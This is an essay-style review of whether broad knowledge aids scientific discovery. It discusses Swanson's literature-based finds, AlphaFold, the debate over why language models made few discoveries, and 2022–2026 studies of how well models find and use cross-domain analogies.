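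These tests started from matches that Kulikowski already knew existed. To look for unknown ones, he added 392 other papers and set aside all the pairs from the original test. Three language models used as judges rated 8 of the top 30 pairs as genuine, and none of 30 random pairs. That is a far better yield than the A-B-C model's, though on a much smaller collection and by a different standard. Some of the connections were not very distant. The top pair, for example, was two papers on estimating the orientation of moving objects.

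Kulikowski then took four cases and replaced one field's specialised method with a standard method from another. In one case, about sixty lines of code for a general statistical method nearly matched the specialised software that hospital pharmacologists use to work out doses. On data from 20 patients, the two estimates of how fast the body clears a drug were 3.90 and 4.00 litres an hour. But he had traced this connection through citations before testing whether the tool could find it, and the other three cases reproduced published equivalences. These cases show that the tool can recover matches between distant fields, but it has not yet produced an important new discovery.

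It also doesn't remove the need for breadth, because a language model has to understand papers on everything from sports rankings to pharmacology. The model doesn't have to connect one field with another, however, and a comparison of words then finds the match. This also didn't require the most capable model available, since Claude Haiku, a small, cheap model, did at least as well as the larger Claude Opus, apparently because it used coarser and more consistent labels.

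### AlphaFold and the choice of question

AlphaFold is the best-known case of a narrow program that made a major scientific advance. It predicts the shape into which a protein's chain of amino acids folds, using the sequence of those amino acids. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and finding it by experiment can take months or years. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. AlphaFold was trained on data about proteins, not distant fields, so a program can make an important advance without broad knowledge.

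Protein folding suited a narrow program unusually well:

- **The question was fixed.** In the 1960s Christian Anfinsen's experiments indicated that the sequence determines the shape, which left biologists with the well-defined problem of predicting one from the other.
- **There was a lot of data.** Experimenters had deposited about 170,000 known structures in a public database.
- **The score was clear.** Since 1994 a regular competition has asked researchers to predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. The score is the average percentage of the chain that lies within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). If those percentages are 80, 90, 96 and 100, the score is 91.5. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4.

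People supplied all of this, and they also drew on other fields when they designed the program. AlphaFold uses the fact that two parts of a protein that tend to mutate together often touch. Kulikowski notes that earlier researchers had predicted such contacts with a model from statistical physics. AlphaFold also uses attention, a technique that computer scientists had made famous in machine translation. A defender of the argument could therefore say that distant knowledge was essential and that the designers had it. This reply defends step 1 well but weakens step 4, because it means that several specialists and a narrow program can do together what the argument assigns to one general mind.

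Other narrow systems need less existing data because they produce their own. In the National Academies' workshop report *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2024), Benji Maruyama of the US Air Force Research Laboratory described a robot that learned to grow carbon nanotubes at controlled rates. It planned an experiment, ran it, analysed the result and started again, about 100 times a day. The question and the measure of success were again fixed in advance.

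A narrow program that has plenty of data and can optimise a score can still fail badly if the people who set it up don't understand the subject. Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, told the same workshop about a review of hundreds of attempts to diagnose COVID-19 with machine learning, none of which proved reliable. He said this was because AI experts had generally worked with large amounts of data but without radiologists.

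For some discoveries, the main difficulty is choosing what score a program should optimize. If Luria had asked a narrow program to find experimental conditions that made his erratic counts steadier, it would have helped him remove the variation that was his best evidence. In Battleday and Gershman's terms, AlphaFold solved an "easy problem", though it was hard in practice, while Luria first had to solve the "hard problem" of finding the right question.

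### Who notices that two ideas fit?

Scientists already pool their specialties, both in mixed laboratories like those Dunbar studied and in the larger teams that have formed as the burden of knowledge has grown. A collection of narrow systems might work the same way, with one predicting protein shapes, another searching the literature and a third running experiments.

The main objection to relying on a team is that somebody must still notice that two specialists' knowledge fits together. Before 1986, medical specialists collectively knew enough to suggest fish oil for Raynaud's, but a group doesn't make a discovery just because its members have the necessary knowledge between them. With 1,000 specialities there are 499,500 possible pairs, and far more combinations of three or four, so nobody can arrange a meeting for each.

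Human specialists can also explain their problems to each other, which gives them an advantage over narrow programs. A crystallographer and a toxicologist can do this because they share a language, a school education and some common sense. AlphaFold can't process a toxicologist's question or identify its connection to protein shapes. Every member of a human team has general intelligence as well as a specialty, so the success of human teams is weaker evidence for collections of narrow programs than it first appears.

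Broadcasting a problem avoids some of this difficulty. The protein crystallographer who won a prize on InnoCentive only had to recognise from the description that her methods could solve the problem. But the company first had to realise it had a problem and describe it in terms an outsider could follow. Luria might well have described the wrong problem, asking outsiders how to make his counts more regular when the irregularity was the evidence he needed.

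Another possibility is to separate suggesting connections from checking them. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told the National Academies workshop that AI was moving from "deep and narrow" systems, such as those for protein folding, to "broad and shallow" ones, such as ChatGPT. He didn't trust the language models of the time to reason soundly, but he thought they could propose many ideas for experts to sort through. For planning, he suggested that a language model could generate possible plans and a specialised program could pick the best. The person or model suggesting connections then needs to know something about many fields, but doesn't need to master any of them or be able to run a research project.

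Noticing a connection is not always enough to draw attention to it. In 1973 a German doctor named Vosgerau reported that injections of magnesium had quickly ended migraine attacks in ten patients. He put the connection in the title of his article, but only two articles cited it in the next fifteen years. In 1988 Swanson published eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine, and he also mentioned Vosgerau's article and two other early reports. Over the next ten years, about 57 articles cited those three reports, and all but two of them also cited Swanson. He guessed that doctors had ignored Vosgerau because they knew too little in 1973 about how magnesium could affect migraine. Swanson was not a doctor, but by collecting eleven possible explanations he seems to have given specialists a reason to look again at Vosgerau's finding.

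## Why did language models that had read so much seem to connect so little?

Don Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome by going through medical titles by hand. By 2023, companies had trained language models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. That August, in the podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, whose company makes the Claude models, why models that had memorized nearly all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure.

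Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He said the models were creative in ordinary ways, such as writing a sonnet in the style of Cormac McCarthy, and drew the connections an ordinary person would draw. He thought they knew enough but weren't yet skilled enough to put it together, and he expected larger models to change that. Patel was puzzled that so much extra knowledge hadn't made up for the modest skill, and Amodei admitted he didn't really have an answer. He guessed that discovery takes both knowledge and skill. Biology seemed especially promising to him because making discoveries there requires knowing a great many things, whereas a physicist has to think up a formula. He thought the models were "on the cusp" of combining what they knew.

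Patel's premise became outdated in 2026. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) mention in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that while they were working on the paper, AI models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials, and to an OpenAI construction in which the equations of fluid flow break down. But people argued over Patel's question for years, and their explanations still matter because they differ on how much broad knowledge helps.

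Patel may also have expected too much of people. Knowing two causes of the same symptom isn't enough to find a cure, and Swanson's idea worked only because fish oil seemed to do the opposite of what the disease does. Nobody has memorised the whole of medicine, so we can't check what such a person would notice. Gick and Holyoak's students had memorised one useful story minutes earlier, and most didn't think of it when they needed it.

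### Did anyone ask, and who got the credit?

Perhaps the models could already make connections and nobody had asked them to. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested this as a quip in 2023. He returned to the question in 2025 in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, where he found it less clear and noted that Patel said he had not been given a good answer by anyone.

Cowen's quip is more plausible than it sounds, given how much a hint helped students with the tumour problem. A model might say nothing about fish oil when a doctor asks about Raynaud's, yet explain the connection well if she asks about fish oil. But she would have to think of fish oil first. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern agrees that models come close to real insight when people give them the right hints. He points out, however, that tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously since late 2022,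 so there should have been at least a few examples of such insight by the time he wrote.

Early in 2025 the AI researcher Cole Wyeth put the complaint more bluntly on an internet forum, writing that language models had never done anything important or contributed one new insight to any science. Abram Demski, another AI researcher, then asked readers for counterexamples. He had heard second-hand about a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis and found nothing useful online. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change, which apparently worked. Months later Wyeth still found the examples weak. One was a mathematical result, and he objected that the model had only filled in a step the researchers could have done themselves. He would have expected more original ideas even from random trial and error.

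The chemist's story suggests that models may also have seemed to connect so little partly because their users get the credit. If she publishes the synthesis, she may not mention the chatbot. She may not even remember where the idea came from. The scientists Dunbar recorded rarely remembered the analogies they had used in a meeting. Even a well-documented case is open to dispute. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) points out that when a model answers a hard question correctly, it may have seen the answer in training or guessed it by luck.

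Both explanations are much more plausible for small discoveries than for large ones. A chemist might forget to credit a chatbot for fixing one step, but a company whose chatbot had found a cure for migraine would almost certainly have announced it.

### Thinking between questions

Gwern's own explanation is that models don't think unless someone prompts them. A researcher keeps thinking about a problem in the shower or on the bus, and sometimes has an idea about something else entirely. Gwern says his essay began this way, while he was writing about the look of video games. A chatbot's weights also ordinarily stay the same after it responds, so it learns nothing lasting from its own thoughts. He compares this to a form of amnesia in which people can't make new memories, and says he knows of nobody with that condition who produced a major new idea.

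He proposes giving models something like daydreams. A program would run this loop in the background:

1. Pick two pieces of knowledge at random from a large store.
2. Ask a model to look for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. Ask a second model, acting as a critic, to score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the good results to the store, so that later rounds can combine them with other things.

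Step 4 lets the loop combine three or more ideas while considering only two items at a time. If A and B make an interesting pair, the program stores the pair and can later combine it with C. This fails when no pair among the three is interesting by itself, but Gwern suspects that such cases are too rare to be worth looking for. The loop also depends on ideas being easier to judge than to invent, just as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to make one up.

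Gwern offers the loop as an example of a possible answer and doesn't claim to know how the brain does it. His evidence is mostly about what having ideas feels like. The one relevant experiment described earlier was discouraging, because students who already had the tumour problem on their minds were no better at noticing that the fortress story could help. He also expects daydreaming to be expensive, because almost all combinations are useless. He guesses it would multiply costs by at most 20, though he then says a good answer might cost a hundred times as much. Few users would pay that for an occasional insight, so he thinks the customers would be researchers and companies that want new training data.

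### The expected answer

Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, blames what the AI field rewards. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says* (2025) reports that he saw the field producing "overly compliant helpers" that fill in the blanks between known facts. He warned that without a change, data centres would be full of "yes-men on servers" and have no Einstein. He wanted models to question their own training data, try approaches that look wrong at first, and ask unexpected questions.

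The way language models are trained helps explain this complaint. The model predicts the next word of a text, and its penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that comes next. Suppose that in a thousand articles on treating Raynaud's, a familiar drug appears at a certain point in 999 and fish oil appears there in one. The model gets the lowest average penalty by giving fish oil a probability of one in a thousand. It has then learned the rare idea as well as it could from those articles, but will hardly ever produce it. Amodei told Patel about a similar danger, that the few words that matter most could get lost among the ordinary ones, though he didn't expect this to stop progress.

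However, Swanson made his discovery by filling in a blank between known facts. If models are good at that, they should have found plenty of others like it. Wolf's argument therefore better explains why models haven't made discoveries like Einstein's than why they haven't made more like Swanson's.

### Half a trillion pairs

Another explanation is that there are too many possible connections. To use invented numbers, a model that has learned a million ideas could pair them in 1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2, or about 500 billion, ways. If one pair in a million is valuable, there are about 500,000 valuable connections to find.

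Now suppose a judge recognises every valuable pair and wrongly passes only 1 per cent of the rest. That is very good judgement by most standards, but it lets through about 5 billion worthless pairs, or 10,000 for each valuable one. More generally, the number of false leads for each true one is

*f*(1 − *p*) / (*s* × *p*),

where *p* is the share of pairs that are valuable, *s* is the share of valuable pairs that the judge passes, and *f* is the share of worthless pairs that it passes. Here *p* is one in a million, *s* is 1 and *f* is 0.01.

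Having a model read all 500 billion pairs might be affordable, at $500 million if each pair cost a tenth of a cent. But testing 5 billion leads at $1,000 each would cost $5 trillion. Both prices are invented too, but an experiment usually costs far more than having a model read two paragraphs, so judging the pairs well matters more than searching them quickly.

A second judge with the same error rate would cut the false leads to 100 for each true one, and a third would cut them to one. This works only if the judges' errors are independent. Three copies of one model would tend to accept the same bad ideas, and different models trained on much the same text might not do much better. Judging is easier in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof with almost no errors. This may be one reason the discoveries that Uzunoglu and colleagues mention came first in mathematics.

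Starting from a problem also helps. A scientist who wants to explain one strange result has only a million pairs to consider, one for each idea that might help explain it. At the same rates, she would have one good lead and 10,000 bad ones. That ratio is as bad as before, but at five minutes per lead she could check them all in about five months of full-time work. A real search can do better than this if it uses a clue such as a shared term, as Preiss and Stevenson's did.

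This argument suggests that breadth can hinder as well as help. A person with 10,000 ideas has about 50 million pairs to consider. The model has a hundred times as many ideas, and so ten thousand times as many pairs. Unless it is also better at picking out the useful pairs, the extra knowledge mostly adds false leads.

### Searching for contradictions

The economist Robin Hanson wants models to compare whole fields. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he describes how he has spent his career applying the tools of one field to the problems of another. Someone who knows *N* fields has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs of fields to connect, so learning a tenth field raises the number from 36 to 45. He says this has made him more productive with age. He also thinks borrowing established ideas from another field is a fairly safe way to be a contrarian, because they turn out wrong less often than unorthodox ideas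 from within a field.

Hanson believes that academics neglect the overlaps between fields. Experts in one field know a simplified, public version of the other and won't accept an argument that relies on the expert version. When they hold a conference on the overlap, they invite the most prestigious people from each side, who usually don't specialise in it. He concludes that different fields have long held beliefs that contradict each other. He proposes having a language model take two distant fields, check whether what it knows about them conflicts, replace the conflicting beliefs with a consistent view, and repeat with the improved beliefs.

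A thousand fields form about half a million pairs, a millionth of the number in the invented example. A contradiction is also a better clue than a vague resemblance, because it means that at least one belief is wrong. But the model still has to work out which one, and many apparent contradictions will come from words that mean different things in different fields, as "rational" can in economics and psychology. If the model settles a conflict wrongly in the first round, it will carry the mistake into all the later ones. The method would also miss Swanson's discovery, since the articles on fish oil and on Raynaud's didn't contradict each other.

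Hanson expects many obstacles and accepts that models may not reason well enough yet. His post gives no concrete examples, and one reader wished for one or two. Readers also predicted that academics would resist such conclusions when their prestige was at stake, whatever a model found, and suggested using forecasts to test academics' claims.

### A model that dreams

In *Discovery by Dreaming*, Zahn, Evans and Eagleman (2026) tried something like Gwern's loop. They observe that dreams combine people and places that have never been together, and suggest that this mixing helps people make discoveries. They tested the idea on two AI systems.

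The first system stores findings from fields such as pharmacology and materials science as short claims. It prompts a language model to find something that claims from different fields have in common. For example, it can find a link between a protein that changes its behaviour once enough molecules have bound to it and a material that changes its structure at a threshold.

To check that such connections were real, Zahn and colleagues also tried pairing fields at random. They warn that a bug in their first version of this control put 9 of the 14 mismatched claims on the same pair of fields, so it didn't really test random pairings. In the corrected version, the judge model accepted all five true pairs and at most one of the five random ones. With so few pairs, the difference is barely significant.

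Zahn and colleagues also withdrew their original headline score. The judge had found a connection nearly 100 per cent of the time, whether the claims came from different fields or the same one, so the score couldn't show that distance made any difference. A judge that accepts nearly every connection would be useless as the critic in Gwern's loop. The system also recovered famous connections from the history of science, but these were probably in the judge's training data. Zahn and colleagues say that a proper test would give the system only older findings and check whether it could predict later discoveries.

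With the second system, they trained connections between fields into the model itself. They used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights whose capacity depends on a number called the rank. They then compared each model's score on a set of test questions with the score of a model that had gone through the same training without the dreams:

| Model | Rank | Training | Change in score (percentage points) |
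|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 128 | Connections between fields | +1.17 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 256 | Connections between fields | +5.64 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 256 | Random pairings | +1.74 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 256 | Connections, twice as much training | −0.37 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 256 | Connections between fields | −0.72 |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | 256 | Connections between fields | −0.92 |

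In the comparison with undreaming models, only the 5.64-point gain is clearly different from zero, and it comes from one small model with one amount of training. About 2 of those points came from the model getting stuck less often in repetitive loops. In a further comparison of models of about the same size, a Qwen model improved in all nine settings tested, while a Mistral model got worse in all nine.

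The questions didn't measure discovery, either. The largest gain was on a group of questions that Zahn and colleagues say test transfer between domains. In one of them, the user asks for help but then writes only "hi", and the judge gave the model full marks for a friendly greeting. Zahn and colleagues conclude that discovery seems to need a separate phase for recombining knowledge, but these results give little support for this.

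### Facts that appear only once

Uzunoglu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data. They focused on *monofacts*, which are facts that appear exactly once in that data. The monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of training examples. Statisticians have long used this kind of count to estimate how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on her list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species she hasn't recorded is about 20 per cent.

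In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used the same estimate to explain hallucinations, the false statements models make up. A model whose probabilities match the frequencies in the world has to leave some probability for statements it has never seen, and most unseen statements are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that discoveries are unseen statements too. They add a *frontier* of statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle. If a quarter of what a model proposes from this frontier is true, the model will make one discovery for every three hallucinations.

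If we ignore some error terms, their theory says that the expected share of discoveries in a model's output lies between

*α*(1 − *ρ*)*μ* and *βμ*,

where *μ* is the monofact rate, *α* and *β* are the lowest and highest chances that a frontier statement is true, and *ρ* is the share of the model's unseen statements that are wild guesses from beyond the frontier. With invented values of 0.2 for *μ*, 0.1 for *α*, 0.5 for *β* and 0.5 for *ρ*, between 1 and 10 per cent of the output would be discoveries.

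To test this, they trained two open models on a public database of materials. The models had to work out a material's chemical formula from its elements, its properties and a description of its crystal structure that didn't reveal the composition. The test used formulas added to the database after the training cutoff. Here, a monofact was a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that occurred in only one training example. The more monofacts the training set contained, the more of the new formulas the models got exactly right. The same was true of a genetics task, where the models had to find a single change to a stretch of DNA that would give it a specified activity.

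The effect remained when the researchers kept the number of examples and the number of different sets of elements fixed, so variety alone doesn't explain it. It disappeared when they repeated the training data three or five times. On materials from the same period as the training data, hallucinations rose along with discoveries. Companies might therefore make their models less inventive when they train them not to say anything unsupported, though Uzunoglu and colleagues didn't test that.

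They count a discovery when a model gives the exact answer recorded in the database. This standard is strict in one way, since a different answer might also have worked. But people had already chosen the question and found the answer, so the models didn't have to notice a promising problem, which is a large part of what Patel was asking about.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested whether learning about one field helps with another. When they trained a model on materials and genetics together, it generally found more materials if the genetics data contained more monofacts, though the increase wasn't steady. At the highest monofact rate, it did slightly better than a model trained on materials alone, but it had also seen twice as many examples in that stage of training, which might account for the difference. A model trained only on the genetics task did much worse on materials, and the number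 of monofacts in its training data made no difference. In this experiment, knowledge from a distant field helped, if at all, only when the model had also studied the field where it was meant to make discoveries.

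## How well do language models find and use analogies in controlled tests?

A language model that misses a connection between two fields may have failed to retrieve the source, map it onto the target, or recognize the match as useful. Controlled tests can distinguish these failures. For instance, researchers can give a model the source, much as Gick and Holyoak gave students a hint about the fortress story, and check whether the model then makes the connection.

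### Letters in an altered alphabet

The early tests supplied both halves of the analogy, so they mainly measured mapping. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on four kinds of problem. In one kind, the string *a b c d* turns into *a b c e*, and the solver has to change *i j k l* in the same way. Most people answer *i j k m*, because the last letter moves on by one. Harder versions double the letters, reverse them or replace them with numbers.

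GPT-3's odds of solving a letter problem were 1.76 times those of the 57 students. If the students had solved 60 per cent, GPT-3 would have solved about 73 per cent. It also filled gaps in grids of numbers more accurately than the average of 40 students, although the best student got every grid right. Problems that were hard for students tended to be hard for GPT-3 too. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 could solve a broad range of analogy problems without training on them.

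Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether the models had relied on familiar material. They made alphabets with between 2 and 20 letters rearranged, and others made of symbols. In one, *b* and *u* are swapped, so the alphabet begins *a u c d*, and the solver has to work from a printed copy. On simple problems, people still did well, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse than with the normal alphabet. The models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet when asked directly, but they often failed to use that information in an analogy.

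*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) describes a version of this experiment in which 136 people did significantly better than any of the three models. The difference was smaller on complex letter problems, where people also did badly. On the number grids, the models' scores fell sharply when the blank was somewhere other than the bottom-right corner, but people's scores didn't. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on the scores of either people or models, which would be surprising if the models depended on familiar symbols.

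*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, attributes models' trouble with strange alphabets to problems with retrieval, abstraction and re-representation (redescribing a problem to reveal a match). Retrieval seems the least likely cause, because the alphabet was in the prompt. Some researchers took such failures as evidence that models only match patterns. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues in response that people fail in similar ways, since their success on a logic problem depends heavily on its subject matter.

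Lewis and Mitchell didn't test models trained to reason step by step, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. In a later experiment described in the survey, Claude 3 matched people on analogies that involved the meanings of words, but GPT-4 and Llama 405B didn't. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), researchers tested whether models were better than people. They gave 846 word analogies to six newer models, including GPT-5-mini, and asked people to judge the models' answers against human ones.

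Analogies between stories are harder for models to find. The AnaloBench collection contains 340 pairs of stories with the same structure. GPT-4 and Claude did little better than chance when they had to find a story's partner in the whole collection. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) found, on another set of stories, that models did well when analogous stories also looked alike on the surface and struggled when they didn't. People have the same weakness when they search their memories.

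### Borrowing from a random source

In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (March 2026), Liu, Dubova and colleagues asked 140 people and seven models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, to invent new features for ten everyday products. In one condition, participants had to borrow a property from a randomly chosen source, such as a cactus, an octopus or a symphony orchestra, so they didn't have to find one themselves. In the other, they had no source and started from a need that the product didn't meet.

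The study collected 1,400 ideas from people and 1,400 from models. Liu and colleagues had o3 rewrite them all in the same style, then had 1,002 people rate the ideas from 1 to 5 on originality, usefulness, feasibility and value as an investment. They also measured how far each source was from its product by comparing their Wikipedia articles.

The average originality of people's ideas rose from 2.57 without a source to 2.93 with one. The seven models together did slightly worse with a source than without one, and the difference was significant until Liu and colleagues left out the closest fifth of the pairings. With a source, the two best-rated models were o3 (3.83) and Claude Sonnet 4 (3.76). For these two, the source made almost no difference overall (0.02 points), but it added 0.12 points in the more distant half of the pairings and 0.24 in the most distant tenth.

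People also benefited more from distant sources. A car inspired by an octopus could drive, climb and swim on eight tentacles, while a sneaker inspired by a sofa just had more cushioning. But unlike the models, which mostly didn't benefit, people benefited from almost any source.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models already reach remote ideas without help. They estimate that three of the models were trained on at least as much language as a person encounters in 6,600 lifetimes. Their suggestion can't explain why the two best-rated models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, gained from distant sources, so they think those models may also be better at mapping. I would treat that gain with caution because the researchers singled out the two models for having the highest ratings with a source, which tends to exaggerate how much the source helped.

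In Gentner's terms, most people also mapped attributes, while the models mapped relations. When asked for a car inspired by a pickle, many people proposed bumpy green paint, while a model proposed tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches. For a backpack inspired by a cactus, people added thorns to deter thieves, and a model added spines that collect drinking water from the air. One of the researchers scored all the borrowed ideas from 1 (pure appearance) to 5 (pure mechanism), and the models' ideas clustered near the top.

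This affected how useful the ideas were. The most original tenth of people's borrowed ideas were about as original as the models' most original ones, but raters scored the people's ideas 0.81 points lower for usefulness. One of these was a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed.

The people may simply have made less effort. Liu and colleagues checked this indirectly by prompting several models to answer like a lazy person, and the models still borrowed mostly mechanisms. When prompted to answer like an artist who notices appearances, the models proposed pickle-green cars too. So the difference between people and models may be partly in which features their answers focus on.

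Mapping was therefore not the models' main problem in this experiment. But inventing a backpack is an easy test of mapping, because almost any remote source will make a backpack unusual, whereas a scientist needs one of the few sources that would solve her problem.

### Writing out the analogy first

In May, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, gave models real research problems and left them to find the source. They took the problems from 50 biomedical papers and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with three kinds of prompt. One simply asked for a solution, and another asked for a solution from a different field. The third had two steps:

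1. The model lists the objects in the problem and the relations between them, then describes a problem in another field with similar relations.
2. The model uses this analogy to look for a method that people in the other field already have.

Each model answered each problem 50 times, which gave 150 answers per problem. The researchers measured the variety of these answers with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. The score would be 1 if all 150 answers were the same and 150 if they had nothing in common. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare a smaller set of answers with published papers and judge whether anyone had already applied the method to the problem.

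| Prompt | Really different solutions among 150 | Solutions judged new, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Find a solution | 5.8 | 2–9% |
| Find a solution from another field | 8.3 | 22–38% |
| Write out an analogy, then find a solution | About 16 | 50–69% |

The second row is the most informative about retrieval. These models were trained on text about thousands of fields, but when asked to borrow from another field, they named only seven or eight different ones per problem across 150 answers. They named more when they had to write out the relations first, but the variety was still modest.

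One of the resulting analogies compares locating activity in the brain with locating earthquakes:

| Brain signals | Earthquakes |
|---|---|
| Active groups of neurons | The points where earthquakes start |
| Brain tissue | The Earth's crust and mantle |
| Electrical signals | Seismic waves |

On both sides of the analogy, hidden sources send out signals, the signals weaken as they cross an uneven material, and sensors on the outside pick up several of them mixed together. From this, the model proposed a standard method for locating earthquakes. When two earthquakes start close together, their waves reach a station through nearly the same rock. If that rock delays both waves by half a second, the difference between their travel times stays the same. Seismologists can therefore use the difference to work out how far apart the earthquakes were without knowing much about the rock.

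The mapping is sensible, but the method probably doesn't work for the brain, because the brain's electrical signals reach sensors on the scalp almost instantly and there are practically no travel times to compare. Like the student who concluded that electrons orbit like planets, the model got a plausible idea from its analogy that somebody still had to check against the physics of the target.

### The same few comparisons

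*On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, August 2026) measured how varied models' analogies are. It tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and five small open ones. Each model produced ten analogies for each test sentence, taken from AnaloBench and two collections of metaphors. GPT-4o-mini then grouped each set of ten by domain. People checked a tenth of these groupings and agreed with 95 per cent of those.

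Even when the prompt asked for creative and diverse analogies, a set of ten typically drew on only two or three domains. Grok 4.5 had the highest average, at 3.5 domains. Given a sentence that began "Don't judge a person", one model kept comparing the person to a book or a quiet river. Different models also produced similar analogies. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of texts are indistinguishable, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.72, so asking a second model may add less variety than one would hope.

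Yuanhao Shen and colleagues describe a trade-off between variety and quality, which GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 5. I averaged their results for Mistral 7B, one of the open models, over the three collections:

| Method | Domains per ten analogies | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Prompt asking for creative and diverse analogies | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| More random choice of words | 2.3 | 4.2 |

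Making the wording more random lowered quality only slightly but added few domains, so it mostly produced different sentences about the same things. Asking for diversity added more than one domain and lowered quality by half a point. Another method, which steers each new answer away from earlier ones, made the text more varied but reduced quality to about 1 out of 5. That score is so low that the researchers' own version of the method may not have worked properly.

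The experiment may make the models look more repetitive than they are. The prompts asked for one analogy at a time, so a model couldn't see that it had already used a book. A person asked the same question ten times, with no memory of the earlier times, might well repeat herself too. The experiment also had no human comparison, so we don't know how many domains ten analogies from one person, or from ten people, would cover.

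The sameness still matters for science, because many scientists ask the same few models for ideas. Copies of a model will tend to suggest the same book, just as they would tend to name the familiar drug for Raynaud's. Ten colleagues may each forget most of what they know, but they will forget different things, so one of them may remember the toll plaza.

### One useful paper among 151

In the October study, *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval directly. They looked for papers that had borrowed an idea from a paper on a different topic. For example, the 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models, which many image generators now use, borrowed from thermodynamics. Its problem was to turn a complicated distribution of data into a simple one, and it drew on a paper about moving a physical system from one equilibrium state to another. The complicated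 distribution corresponds to the first state and the simple one to the second.

Jung and colleagues found such pairs through citations. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected about 91 per cent of citations between topics, mostly because they only gave background, and a second model checked the rest. GPT-6 Astra then wrote a short question that stated the borrower's problem without revealing the solution. This produced 1,300 test questions in 26 fields. For each question, a search tool had to rank the useful paper and 150 decoys that a model had judged not useful. A third of the decoys were on the same topic as the question.

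| Method | Useful paper in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Random order | 7% |
| SPECTER2, a search tool built for scientific papers | 9% |
| Matching words | 16% |
| The best existing search tools | 26% |
| Matching words after a language model imagines an answer | 44% |
| A search tool trained on similar pairs | 70% |
| A language model reading the candidates | 81% |

Most of these search tools look for similar texts, so they favour papers on the same subject. Scientists usually want that, but it makes a useful paper harder to find when it is on a different subject. The language model in the last row, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ranked the right paper first 58 per cent of the time.

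A language model can usually recognise the useful source when it is shown alongside 150 others, but is much less likely to produce that source unprompted, as the May study showed. This suggests that supplying the source removes much of the difficulty in this task, as the hint did for Gick and Holyoak's students. It didn't in the March study, because the sources were random and most weren't especially useful.

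The comparison between studies is rough because the tasks and models differed. The model was also given only 151 papers. A database of 10 million papers is about 66,000 times as large, and having a language model read all of it for every question would be slow and expensive. A cheaper search has to produce the shortlist first, and existing tools usually leave out the useful paper.

The trained tools are therefore the most encouraging part of the study. Jung and colleagues trained an existing tool on 10,573 pairs of problems and useful papers, and its success rate rose from 25 to 70 per cent. In a separate test, they trained two smaller tools without any examples from one of four broad areas, such as the health sciences, and both still improved in that area. The same amount of ordinary training data hardly helped. A search tool can apparently learn something general about what makes a distant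 paper useful, even if it cannot plan or carry out research.

Some of the pairs are not very distant, however. One matches a project on cotton flowers with a collection of gene sequences from tilapia, a fish. Dunbar would have counted this as a comparison between organisms, the most common kind in the laboratories he studied. About 80 per cent of the useful papers came from outside the borrower's field, but only 45 per cent came from a different broad area.

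### Which matches are any good?

Recognising a useful paper among decoys is easier than judging a new idea, because somebody has already shown that the paper was useful. In the May study, four biomedical AI researchers compared 50 pairs of solutions, each with one from the prompt that asked for an analogy and one from the prompt that only asked for another field. They found the analogy-based solution more novel 78 per cent of the time, but called only 67 per cent of the analogy-based solutions reasonable, compared with 86 per cent of the others.

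They also barely agreed on which of the analogy-based solutions were reasonable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.155 for these solutions and 0.416 for the others. So distant ideas seem to be wrong more often and also harder to judge. This matters a great deal if false leads are what make searching for connections take so much work, as the earlier arithmetic suggested.

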